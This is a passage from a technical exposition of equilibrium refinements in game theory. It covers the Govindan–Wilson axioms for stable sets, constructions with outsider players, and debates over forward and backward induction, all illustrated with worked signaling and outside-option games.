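Weak now gets a third option, in which a coin toss determines the signal. If she takes it, the Entrant's payoffs are those he would expect if both types had tossed coins independently. So if the toss produces a strong signal, the Entrant gets −0.8 on average from fighting and 0 from retreating, as if he faced Strong with probability 0.9. Weak gets what an even mixture of the two signals would give her, minus a small penalty ε. The mixture dominates the option, so she never takes it in equilibrium.

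The option meets the conditions of Axiom D*. The map *f* translates it into both types mixing evenly. Strong's signal makes no difference when Weak takes the option, so Strong ranks her signals as before. The Entrant's payoffs match those under this translation by construction.

The same table also describes a tree in which Weak first chooses whether to send the weak signal and, if she declines, chooses between the strong signal and the new option. The strong signal gives her −1 − 2*x*, and the option gives her half of that, minus ε. With *x* = 1 and ε = 0.1, the payoffs are −3 and −1.6. She prefers the option for every *x* in the component if ε is below 1.

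Suppose Weak declines the weak signal by mistake with a small probability *e*. She then almost always takes the option, which produces a strong signal half the time. Strong accounts for 0.45*e* of these signals and Weak for 0.05*e*. Strong signals that Strong sends by her own mistake only raise her share. The Entrant therefore believes the probability that he faces Strong is close to 0.9 or higher, and he retreats. No sequential equilibrium of this tree has the weak-signal outcome, so by Axioms B and D* no solution of the original game has it either.

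The result depends on the proportions the analyst chose for the new option. If the option had Weak send the strong signal half the time and Strong send it 1% of the time, the Entrant would fight and the weak-signal component would survive. But the axioms require a solution to survive every irrelevant addition to the game, just as stability requires it to survive every tremble, so one failure rules the component out. The strong-signal component survives every such addition for the same reason it survives every tremble, which is that Weak can send the off-path signal on purpose.

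This construction works because Weak and Strong never both move in the same play of a signaling game, so Weak does not care what her option does to Strong's signal. In a general game tree, a player's option could not take over someone else's move without affecting her own payoff, so Govindan and Wilson add outsiders, players who are not in the original game.

### Two outsiders who discipline the Entrant

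Two new players, o₁ and o₂, play a game of their own. With o₁'s payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Middle | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |

Player o₁ can take Top for a certain payoff of 2. If she does not, o₂ chooses between Left and Right without knowing whether she played Middle or Bottom. Let μ be the probability he gives to Middle. His expected payoff is 2(1 − μ) from Left and μ from Right, so he prefers Left if μ is below 2/3 and Right if it is above.

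Player o₁ takes Top in every equilibrium. If o₂ were certain to choose Left, she would play Middle for 3, but then he would prefer Right. If he were certain to choose Right, she would play Bottom for 3, and he would prefer Left. If he randomizes, o₁ can use both Middle and Bottom only when each gives her 1.5, which is less than the 2 from Top. She stays with Top as long as he chooses Left with a probability between 1/3 and 2/3. He is willing to randomize only if he is indifferent, so

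2(1 − μ) = μ, which gives μ = 2/3.

If o₁ fails to take Top, o₂ must therefore believe that Middle is exactly twice as likely as Bottom.

To connect the two games, suppose the Entrant sees a strong signal from Strong when o₁ plays Middle, whatever Strong chose. When o₁ plays Bottom, the Entrant sees a strong signal from Weak, whatever Weak chose. In equilibrium o₁ plays neither, so the insiders' game is unaffected.

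This alone does not eliminate the weak-signal component. Suppose o₁ plays Middle by mistake with probability 2*e* and Bottom with probability *e*, and Weak sends the strong signal by her own mistake with probability 100*e*. The total weight on Weak is then 0.1 × 101*e* = 10.1*e*, against 0.9 × 2*e* = 1.8*e* for Strong, so the Entrant would still fight.

So the analyst also gives Weak a slightly dominated option. As before, Weak prefers it to the strong signal once she has declined the weak one. This time the option replaces o₁'s choice with Bottom. When Weak uses it, the Entrant sees a strong signal, and o₂ sees that o₁ has apparently left Top. The option does not change Strong's signal.

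Weak's mistakes now count in o₂'s belief. Let *m* be the probability that o₁ plays Middle, *b* the probability that she plays Bottom, and *w* the probability that Weak takes the option. Since o₂ must be indifferent,

*m* = 2(*b* + *w*).

Strong signals from Weak have total weight 0.1(*b* + *w*), apart from a negligible number that she sends directly. Those from Strong have weight at least 0.9*m* = 1.8(*b* + *w*). The odds are at least 18 to 1 in favor of Strong, so the Entrant retreats and Strong deviates. If Weak slips more often, o₁ must play Middle more often for o₂ to remain indifferent, which raises the number of strong signals from Strong in proportion.

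The Entrant's payoffs after these forced signals must be the same as in the original game. Govindan and Wilson show that if payoffs off the equilibrium path can instead be arbitrary, for both added players and added strategies, the resulting axioms, called D and I, are stronger. Together with Axiom B, these axioms lead to essential components instead. In a generic game tree, each solution of the reduced normal form is then an essential set.

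One could object that the outsiders are relevant, because in the original game the Entrant could believe that Weak had deviated, and the outsiders rule out that belief. Govindan and Wilson answer that the enlarged game only selects among beliefs that were already available in the original game, and that the insiders' preferences given each belief stay the same. Whether the axiom is convincing depends on whether a solution may rely on a belief that disappears when outsiders start playing a game that nobody expects to matter.

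### The player who mimics

In the entry-signaling game, one fixed pattern of mistakes is enough to remove the bad component. Other sets of equilibria survive every fixed pattern and fail only when the pattern responds to how the players play the game. The general proof needs one outsider who chooses the pattern and a second who gives the first a reason to change it.

Gul's game illustrates the principle, although its KM-stable pair is not connected and so could not be a solution here. Player 1 stays out in both members of the pair because players 2 and 3 plan to both choose *a* in one and both choose *b* in the other. At least one of these plans survives, whatever share α of her mistaken entries leads to *a*.

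One outsider, the guide, names a value of α. He prefers to name 0 when players 2 and 3 plan *a*, and 1 when they plan *b*. Another outsider, the mimic, gets 1 for naming the same value as the guide and 0 otherwise. The mimic's value determines what player 1 does when she enters by mistake. If players 2 and 3 plan *a*, the guide names 0 and the mimic copies him. Player 1's mistaken entries then always lead to *b*, so players 2 and 3 want to switch to *b*. If they plan *b*, the guide and the mimic both name 1, and players 2 and 3 want to switch to *a*, so neither equilibrium survives.

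Suppose that a solution of a general game contains no stable set. Then there is a continuous rule that takes each pair of a tremble and a nearby equilibrium and assigns it a tremble other than the one in the pair. Govindan and Wilson build a game in which the guide's best reply approximates this rule and the mimic copies the guide. The mimic chooses a full pattern of mistakes, *p*, for all the insiders. If the insiders played an equilibrium from the suspect set with mistakes following *p*, the guide would choose something other than *p*, and the mimic would want to switch to the guide's choice. The construction needs three more parts to work.

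The guide has to respond to the insiders' beliefs, so further outsiders report how likely the insiders' actions are relative to one another. If two actions have probabilities *q* and *r*, an outsider who reports λ gets

2λ*q* + 2(1 − λ)*r* − (λ² + (1 − λ)²)(*q* + *r*).

This is largest at λ = *q*/(*q* + *r*). For example, if *q* = 0.02 and *r* = 0.01, the best report is 2/3. Honest reports remain best however small the probabilities become, so they reveal beliefs at information sets that play almost never reaches.

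The pattern *p* also has to replace every insider's play equally often. The construction ensures this with a separate signaling game that has one sender type for each of the *N* insiders, all equally likely. A sender who chooses the high signal gets *N*. After the low signal, the receiver guesses the sender's type and wins 1 if he is right. The sender gets 0 if the guess is right and *N* + 1 if it is wrong. In equilibrium every type sends the high signal, which requires that the receiver would guess each type with probability at least 1/(*N* + 1) after the low signal, since otherwise that type would gain by sending it. The receiver is willing to make all *N* guesses only if he thinks all the types are equally likely to have sent the low signal. Whenever a type sends the low signal by mistake, *p* replaces the corresponding insider's play. The receiver's indifference therefore ensures that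 *p* replaces every insider's play equally often, just as o₂'s indifference fixed the ratio of Middle to Bottom.

Finally, the insiders might make mistakes that do not follow *p*. So after provisionally choosing a strategy, each insider can switch to a slightly dominated option, which gives him the payoff of a strategy of his choice, less a penalty ε at some endpoints. To everyone else he appears to have played according to *p*, and the option counts as a low signal from his sender type. An insider would rather take the option than make a mistake that lowers his payoff by more than ε, so large mistakes that do not follow *p* become negligible.

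Suppose a quasi-perfect equilibrium of this game corresponds to a member of the suspect set. The insiders' mistakes then follow the mimic's pattern *p*, so the guide prefers patterns that do not include *p*, and the mimic has to follow him, which is a contradiction. The enlarged game does have quasi-perfect equilibria, because the rule can match a pair's own tremble outside the suspect set. If a solution concept satisfying Axioms D*, I* and B selected the suspect set, D* and I* would make the set's translation a solution of the enlarged game, and B would require that translation to contain a quasi-perfect equilibrium. It contains none, so no such concept can select the suspect set.

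The outsiders choose from a finite grid, fine enough that the guide's approximation of the rule still never agrees with the mimic's pattern. Govindan and Wilson stress that the conditions defining irrelevant additions concern only the insiders' individual decisions and do not impose a fixed-point problem. Backward induction imposes one for each enlarged game, and these games are varied enough that a set solving all of the problems must be stable.

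### Dropping one axiom at a time

Each of the three axioms is needed. For example, perfect equilibrium of the normal form satisfies D* and I* but not B. Govindan and Wilson illustrate this with a centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to end the game. All its equilibria lie in a single component, and only one is a backward induction equilibrium, but others are also perfect. The game between Row and Column has the same property. If Row stops at once and Column would stop with probability 2/3 and otherwise wait until the fourth move, the equilibrium is perfect but is not a backward induction equilibrium.

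To show that I* is needed, Govindan and Wilson use the game in which player 1 chooses among Out, L and R, and Out gives each player a payoff of 2. They define a concept that selects the stable sets in every game, but in this game and in games that add strongly irrelevant dominated strategies to it, the concept also accepts the component in which player 1 chooses Out. It satisfies B because player 1 makes a single choice and the tree has no subgames that could reveal a bad plan, and it satisfies D* by construction. It fails I* because it rejects Out in the equivalent game where player 1 chooses in two steps.

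Govindan and Wilson use the three-player entry-signaling game in the same way for D*. The concept selects stable sets in all games except this one and the games that strongly embed it, where it accepts both components. These concepts are artificial, and nobody would propose them for use. They prove that no two of the axioms imply the third, but not that these exact formulations are necessary. Govindan and Wilson say they cannot yet tell whether milder versions of D* and I* would suffice.

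### Where the theorem stops

The 2025 theorem covers only generic payoffs. With these payoffs, the set of trembles paired with their equilibria has, after a suitable transformation, the same dimension as the set of trembles. A set that is not stable then always gives a fixed-point problem with no solution, which the outsiders can turn into a game. With nongeneric payoffs the dimensions usually differ, and Govindan and Wilson do not know what axiom would justify the extra condition in Mertens's definition. They have also studied metastable sets, which are based directly on the fixed-point property and coincide with stable sets in generic game trees. Metastable sets satisfy only weaker forms of the requirement that added players should not matter, so they suggest that metastability and Axiom I* together might imply stability.

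In a generic game where everyone sees every move, the stable outcome is the backward induction outcome. In nongeneric games, a stable set can include other outcomes too. Govindan and Wilson cite an example by Mertens in which player 1 ends the game immediately in the only backward induction solution, but the only stable set is a whole component of admissible equilibria with a continuum of outcomes.

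With more than two players, a solution that satisfies the axioms must contain a stable set but need not be one. For example, essential components satisfy B, D* and I* but are typically larger than the stable sets inside them. The 2012 theorem gave the stronger result, that a solution is a stable set, because in two-player games an equilibrium is admissible exactly when it is perfect, and stable sets are connected components of perfect equilibria. Adding admissibility to the 2025 axioms does not give this stronger result. Adding an axiom that solutions be as small as possible would, but Govindan and Wilson reject it because it has no basis in a theory of decisions. In generic games the difference does not affect predictions, because a solution and the stable set inside it have the same outcome.

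Axiom B also requires the equilibrium to be quasi-perfect. Govindan and Wilson would have preferred to require a sequential equilibrium, which they regard as the mildest extension of subgame perfection, but their method of proof needs the stronger concept. Every sequential equilibrium is quasi-perfect for generic payoffs, but the enlarged games in the proof may have nongeneric payoffs.

Quasi-perfect equilibrium, the stronger concept, has merits of its own. In an example by van Damme, player 1 either chooses between payoffs of 1 and 0 herself or lets player 2 make the same choice for both of them. Letting him choose is part of a sequential equilibrium, but quasi-perfect equilibrium rules it out because she gains nothing and risks his mistakes. Someone who accepts sequential equilibrium but not this argument need not accept the theorem's conclusion, because it is still an open question whether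 the result holds with sequential equilibrium in Axiom B.

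## Where forward induction and backward induction disagree

Under backward induction, players expect one another to choose rationally from now on, whatever has happened so far. Under forward induction, they also assume, as long as they can, that the others chose rationally in the past. A player therefore tries to explain an unexpected move as a deliberate choice and to infer what the mover plans to do next. The intuitive criterion uses this reasoning to infer a sender's type. In games without types, players can use it to infer one another's intentions.

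### What an unexpected move reveals

In the two-step version of the earlier game with an outside option, player 1 first chooses between Out, which gives both players 2, and In. After In, she chooses L or R while player 2 chooses *l* or *r*. L and *l* give (3, 1), R and *r* give (1, 3), and any mismatch gives both players 0.

Out survives backward induction in this tree because player 1 may expect R and *r* after In. But if player 2 sees her choose In, he knows that she has given up 2 and that R could never give her more than 1. If she is rational, she must be planning L, so he should answer *l*. She can foresee this, so she chooses In and gets 3.

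Hillas and Kohlberg reach the same conclusion without forward induction, by adding a redundant strategy to a very similar game. With the payoffs used here, the added strategy is a lottery, available to player 1 after In, that takes Out three quarters of the time and plays L otherwise. It gives her 2.25 against *l* and 1.5 against *r*, while R gives her 0 and 1, so she never plays R. Player 2 does better with *l* against both L and the lottery, so he chooses *l*, and she chooses L. Out is no longer a backward induction outcome. Hillas and Kohlberg report that backward induction combined with invariance gave the forward induction result in every example they examined, including those that Cho and Kreps had used to argue that stability is too strong.

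### Four versions of backward induction

The two principles conflict when backward induction means more than this. Kohlberg and Mertens wrote in 1986 that its meaning is clear in games where everyone sees every move and ambiguous in other games. Game theorists have used at least four versions of the requirement:

- In a game where everyone sees every move, the solution gives the outcome that the analyst finds by working back from the end.
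- A solution of the whole game induces a solution in every subgame.
- Every solution of a subgame is part of some solution of the whole game.
- A solution contains at least one backward induction equilibrium, for example a sequential one.

If we accept forward induction, the game with the outside option is a counterexample to the third version. R and *r* form a strict equilibrium of the stage after In, so they are a solution under any reasonable theory when that stage is a game by itself, but they are not part of the forward induction solution of the whole game. Man (2009), in *Forward Induction Equilibrium*, explains that players can learn something about each other's intentions from how they reached a subgame, and that there is no good reason to make them ignore it. The game does not contradict the second version, because the solution of the whole game induces L and *l*, which also solve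 the stage.

### After a move that a rational player would not make

A game from Hillas and Kohlberg is a counterexample to the second version. Player 1 chooses T, which ends the game with payoffs (3, 3), or B. After B, player 2 chooses L, which ends the game with payoffs (4, 1), or R. After R, player 1 chooses U for (0, 0) or D for (2, 2). Both players see every move.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
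| B, then U | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B, then D | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

By backward induction, player 1 would choose D at the end, so player 2 would choose R, and player 1 therefore takes T at the start. But the game's only stable set includes every equilibrium in which player 1 takes T and player 2 would choose L with a probability *q* of at most 1/2. In most of these equilibria, player 2's plan is not a solution of the subgame that starts with his move, where R is the only sensible choice.

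The trembles explain the extra equilibria. Player 2 gets 1 from L, and from R he gets 2 times the probability that player 1 continues with D. If her mistaken plans lead to D more often than to U, he chooses R. If they lead to U more often, he shifts towards L. Once *q* reaches 1/2, B followed by D gives her 4*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 3, the same as T, so she can deliberately play it often enough to make D as likely as U. He is then willing to keep *q* at 1/2.

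Hillas and Kohlberg argue that player 2 need not rule out U after B, even though D is better for player 1, because B has already put her rationality in doubt. If she believes that player 2 is rational and expects him to go on believing that she is, she expects him to answer B with R, which gives her 2, whereas T would have given her 3. So if she plays B, player 2 has to give up one of these assumptions, and he has no compelling reason to keep the assumption that she is rational, which implies D. The only remaining evidence about what she expected from him is that she was supposed to take T, which requires only that *q* be at most 1/2.

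This argument would not persuade someone who regards B as a slip, since a person who slips once can still choose well afterwards. Invariance gives a stronger reason for accepting the whole set. Suppose player 1 first decides whether to take T and, if she declines, commits to a plan without seeing player 2's choice. Her plans include an added lottery that takes T three quarters of the time and otherwise plays B followed by U. The lottery gives her 2.25 + *q*, and B followed by D gives her 2 + 2*q*. If *q* were below 1/4, she would choose the lottery, and player 2 would expect U and choose L. If *q* were above 1/4, she would choose B followed by D, and he would choose R. Backward induction in this tree therefore requires *q* = 1/4. Lotteries with other weights give the other values between 0 and 1/2. Anyone who accepts invariance and wants the solution to contain a backward induction equilibrium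 of every equivalent tree must include all these values.

Player 1 takes T throughout the set, so the dispute does not affect what an observer would see.

### When redrawing the tree changes the outcome

Mertens's game with ties is a counterexample to the first version. Payoffs here and in the table list player 1's first. Player 1 can end the game with T, for (0, 0), or continue. If she continues, player 2 can end the game with G, for (1, −1), or with L, for (0, 0). If he also continues, she can end it with M, for (−2, −1), or play B. After B, he chooses between (−1, 1) and (−3, 0). The rows of the table are his plans, and R and S are the two in which he continues.

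| | T | M | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0, 0 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| L | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| R | 0, 0 | −2, −1 | −1, 1 |
| S | 0, 0 | −2, −1 | −3, 0 |

At the last move, player 2 prefers (−1, 1). Player 1 would therefore choose B at the move before, since −1 is better than −2. Player 2 would then continue for a payoff of 1, so player 1 chooses T at the start to avoid losing 1. These strategies form the only subgame perfect equilibrium.

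Hillas and Kohlberg add two redundant strategies. X takes T with probability 0.9 and plays M otherwise. Y plays L with probability 0.86, G with probability 0.1 and S with probability 0.04. They then redraw the tree so that player 2 first decides whether to take L, player 1 next decides whether to take T, and if neither does, both choose at the same time from what is left:

| | M | B | X |
|---|---|---|---|
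| G | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 0.1, −0.1 |
| R | −2, −1 | −1, 1 | −0.2, −0.1 |
| S | −2, −1 | −3, 0 | −0.2, −0.1 |
| Y | 0.02, −0.14 | −0.02, −0.1 | 0.002, −0.014 |

R no longer works as a threat. Against R, player 1 loses least with X, which usually stops the game. Against X, player 2 loses least with Y, and against Y, player 1 prefers M. M and Y form the only equilibrium of this stage. Player 1 would get 0.02 from it, so she no longer takes T. Player 2 would lose 0.14, so he takes L. The unique subgame perfect equilibrium is now M and L, in which player 2 stops the game instead of player 1.

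Both players get 0 in either case, and the example depends on that tie. Still, the two trees have the same reduced normal form, and backward induction gives a different ending in each. A solution that respects invariance must contain both endings, as the game's stable set does.

Only the fourth version survives all three games. It is also the one that Govindan and Wilson use, with quasi-perfect equilibrium, as Axiom B.

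### Stronger and rival definitions of forward induction

Kohlberg and Mertens captured part of forward induction by requiring a stable set to contain a stable set of the game that remains after deleting a strategy that is not a best reply to any equilibrium in the set. Van Damme argued in 1989 that forward induction intuitively requires more. In his view, if a player chooses between an outside option and a two-player game, and exactly one equilibrium of that game gives her more than the option, she should enter the game and both players should play that equilibrium.

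Stable sets can violate this requirement. Van Damme's example is the 1989 game discussed earlier, in which player 1 either takes T for a payoff of 2 or chooses between U and D while player 2 chooses L, C or R. U gives her 3 unless he chooses C, in which case she gets 0. D gives her 3 if he chooses C and 0 otherwise. If she declines T, U and L form an equilibrium that gives her 3. In the other two equilibria of this stage, player 2 chooses C half the time and she gets only 1.5. Van Damme's requirement therefore rules out T, but the game still has two Mertens-stable sets in which she takes it.

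Hillas and Kohlberg defend those sets. If player 2 would choose L with probability 1/3 and C with probability 2/3, D gives player 1 exactly 2 and U gives her only 1. If she then declines T, he has no reason to be sure that she chose U, so he does not have to answer L. They also point out that van Damme only calls the other outcomes implausible, which is a weaker criticism than saying someone would have a reason to depart from them. However, Nöldeke and Samuelson found support for the requirement in a model of learning with occasional mutation, which leads to a version of it.

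Govindan and Wilson proposed a general definition of forward induction in 2009, which Man restates and then modifies. A strategy is relevant to an outcome if it is optimal in some equilibrium with that outcome. The outcome satisfies forward induction if it can arise when players attribute unexpected moves to relevant strategies wherever those strategies could explain the moves. The equilibria are weakly sequential, Reny's concept, which requires a player's plan to be optimal only at points that the plan itself does not rule out. In the game with the outside option, player 1 takes Out as long as player 2 would choose *l* with probability at most 2/3. At exactly 2/3, L also gives her 2, so L is relevant. R never gives her more than 1, so it is irrelevant, and player 2 must attribute In to L.

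For generic two-player games, Govindan and Wilson proved that an outcome satisfies their definition of forward induction if it remains a sequential equilibrium outcome in every equivalent game tree. This result confirms part of what Hillas and Kohlberg had seen in examples.

Man shows, however, that the 2009 definition depends on the tree. If player 2 has to choose between *l* and *r* without knowing whether player 1 took Out, his information set is on the equilibrium path, and he correctly believes that she took Out. The definition does not restrict his belief further, so Out satisfies it. Any payoff table can describe a game in which everyone moves at once, so every Nash outcome satisfies the definition in some tree.

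Man therefore defines forward induction on the payoff table. As the trembles shrink, each player's irrelevant strategies must become negligibly likely relative to the relevant ones. The test then repeats, judging relevance only by the equilibria that passed the previous round, until nothing changes. Every generic game has an equilibrium that passes, because whenever a KM-stable set has a single outcome, that outcome passes. In signaling games the concept is at least as strict as the intuitive criterion. In the game where player 1 can take T for 3, it even selects the same single plan as backward induction. B followed by D can match T, while B followed by U gives at most 2 when *q* is at most 1/2, so player 2 must expect D and choose R.

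But Man's concept can also fail backward induction altogether. In Gul's game, player 1 can stay out for a payoff of 2, and if she enters, all three players choose *a* or *b*. Her only sequential equilibrium choice is to enter. Suppose players 2 and 3 would each choose *a* with probability about 0.15. Entering and choosing *a* then gives her 2, the same as staying out, so that plan is relevant to the outcome in which she stays out. By symmetry, so is entering and choosing *b*. Forward induction therefore doesn't determine which mistake is more likely, and players 2 and 3 may plan to choose *a* together because they expect her to choose *a*.

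The obvious objection is that player 1 would choose *b* if she knew what players 2 and 3 planned to do. Man replies that if she knew their plan, she would have stayed out. Her entry shows that she either is not maximizing her payoff or is wrong about what they will do, and if she is wrong, she might well choose *a*. Players 2 and 3 could reason this way, but their plan then works only as long as player 1 misunderstands it, and she has no reason to.

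Man's concept also fails iterated dominance, as the next game shows. Player 1 chooses a column, player 2 chooses a row, and her payoff comes first:

| | T | M | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 3, 3 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |
| C | 2, 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |
| R | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

The equilibrium (T, L) passes the test. M and B are both irrelevant, so player 2 may think M is the more likely mistake, which favors L over C. But if the analyst deletes only M, which T strictly dominates, then C weakly dominates L and the equilibrium fails. It survives only if the analyst deletes all the irrelevant strategies at once.

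Backward and forward induction are compatible in generic games. Man shows that every generic game tree has an outcome that satisfies both, and that this outcome also satisfies backward induction in every equivalent tree.

### A coin toss that hides a player's intentions

Gul and Pearce (1992), in *Forward Induction and Public Randomization*, challenge the forward induction inference. Suppose that in the game with the outside option, both players see a fair coin toss after player 1 has chosen In. They plan to play L and *l* after heads and R and *r* after tails. Each pair is an equilibrium of the stage, so the plan is consistent with backward induction. In is now worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 to player 1, the same as Out. If she goes in, player 2 no longer has to conclude that she intends to play L whatever happens, because she may have been indifferent between In and Out.

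One could object that this belief is contrived. Gul and Pearce answer by letting player 1 deliberately choose In with a tiny probability, which does not lower her payoff. Choosing In is then part of the equilibrium, so it does not surprise player 2, and forward induction, which interprets unexpected moves, does not apply.

If a finite game proceeds in periods, with everyone informed of earlier choices and a public random event before each period, every subgame perfect outcome provably survives a weak form of forward induction. For generic payoffs, some equilibrium with almost the same outcome survives a strong form.

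The result does not affect the use of forward induction to infer a sender's private type. It also depends on a random event that both players see after the choice meant as a signal and before the next choice. Gul and Pearce consider such events common in real life. More generally, they attribute the force of forward induction to gaps in the set of payoffs available in the rest of the game. In the example, a pure equilibrium after In gives player 1 either 1 or 3, so giving up 2 is informative. It stops being informative once players can produce payoffs in between, such as by talking to each other between periods.

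### Is the axiom circular?

Brandenburger and Friedenberg (2009), in *What is an Axiom for Backward Induction?*, object to the fourth version of the requirement. They argue that an axiom should state a property of a solution directly, but "a solution contains a sequential equilibrium" refers to another solution concept. Kohlberg and Mertens had similar doubts, and wrote that properties like this one "cannot serve as a definition or an axiom".

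Brandenburger and Friedenberg propose a replacement, which they call the Difference property. It involves solving a subgame, deleting from the tree every move that the solution never uses there, and then solving the smaller tree. The property holds if every solution of the original tree gives outcomes that some smaller tree of this kind also allows. Combined with existence and a mild rationality condition, it yields the usual backward induction outcome in games where everyone sees every move and there are no relevant ties.

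Sequential equilibrium has the property, but proper equilibrium does not, even though every proper equilibrium is sequential. In their example, Ann can go Left for a payoff of 1, which falls to 0 if Bob then slips. If she goes Right, Bob should continue to a stage in which she can secure an average of 1, but he might slip and choose Out, which gives her 1/2. Ann goes Left in a proper equilibrium because Bob's slip after Right can be far more likely than his slip after Left. But Out is strictly dominated for Bob, so solving the part of the game after Right removes it. Ann then risks a slip only if she goes Left, so she does not go Left in any proper equilibrium of the smaller game.

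A solution concept that satisfies backward induction can have a stricter version that does not. Brandenburger and Friedenberg conclude that adding axioms to the requirement that a solution contain a sequential equilibrium may lead to a solution that violates backward induction.

The Difference property conflicts with admissibility and existence in some games with ties. Suppose Ann chooses between two branches, and on each of them Bob can give her 2 by choosing well or less by making a mistake that also hurts him. If the analyst solves the left branch first, Left gives 2 for certain and Right might not, so admissibility requires Left. If the analyst solves the right branch first, admissibility requires Right. This example leaves open whether the conflict disappears without such ties.

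The property can also be too weak. In Gul's game, the subgame after player 1 enters has only one equilibrium, in which every player randomizes between both actions. Because this equilibrium uses every move, nothing is deleted and the smaller tree is the original tree. The KM-stable pair in which player 1 stays out therefore satisfies the property, although it contains no subgame perfect equilibrium. Replacing the subgame with its expected payoffs would rule the pair out, since player 1 would get 2.75 from entering and only 2 from staying out. Brandenburger and Friedenberg consider that variant, but they see no clear way to extend it to solutions that are sets.

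The circularity objection is correct about the form of Axiom B, which takes its content from quasi-perfect equilibrium. But the objection is less damaging to Govindan and Wilson's theorem, because readers can judge quasi-perfect equilibrium directly by asking whether players should reply optimally to small mistakes at every information set. Readers who think players should can then use the theorem to see what follows.

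### Backward induction without equilibrium

A different response is to define backward induction reasoning without assuming that players know each other's strategies. Catonini and Penta (2022), in *Backward Induction Reasoning beyond Backward Induction*, do this for games where players see all earlier actions but may have private information. Their concept, Backwards Rationalizability, deletes strategies in rounds. A strategy survives a round if, at every point in the game, it is optimal given some belief that the others will continue with strategies that survived the previous round. The others' past moves need not fit those strategies, because a player may regard the moves as mistakes.

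In the game with the outside option, the plan "In, then R" is eliminated in the first round because Out is better. The plan "Out, but R if I were to go in" survives, so if player 1 goes in, player 2 may believe that she did so by accident and will now play R, and he may answer *r*. Out therefore remains possible. David Pearce's extensive-form rationalizability (1984) instead requires players to explain a surprise as deliberate whenever they can. Player 2 then has to expect L, and only In, L and *l* survive. Neither concept assumes equilibrium, so they differ only in how players interpret a surprise.

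Catonini and Penta prove that the predictions from any point in a game onward depend only on the rest of the game. An analyst can therefore compute them by working backwards from the end, even when players have private information. Catonini and Penta also prove that a strategy survives exactly when some type of player uses it in an equilibrium for some specification of what players initially believe about each other. This equilibrium concept requires only sequential rationality and Bayesian updating, and it reduces to subgame perfection when nobody has private information.

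Their definition avoids the circularity objection and isolates the view of mistakes that makes backward induction work. But its predictions are often weak. In Gul's game, both actions survive for all three players after entry, so player 1 may stay out because she expects the other two to agree. If the definition replaced Axiom B, it would therefore accept the KM-stable pair in Gul's game, which Kohlberg and Mertens regarded as a defect of their own solution. The definition also allows a receiver to believe anything about the sender's type after an unexpected signal.
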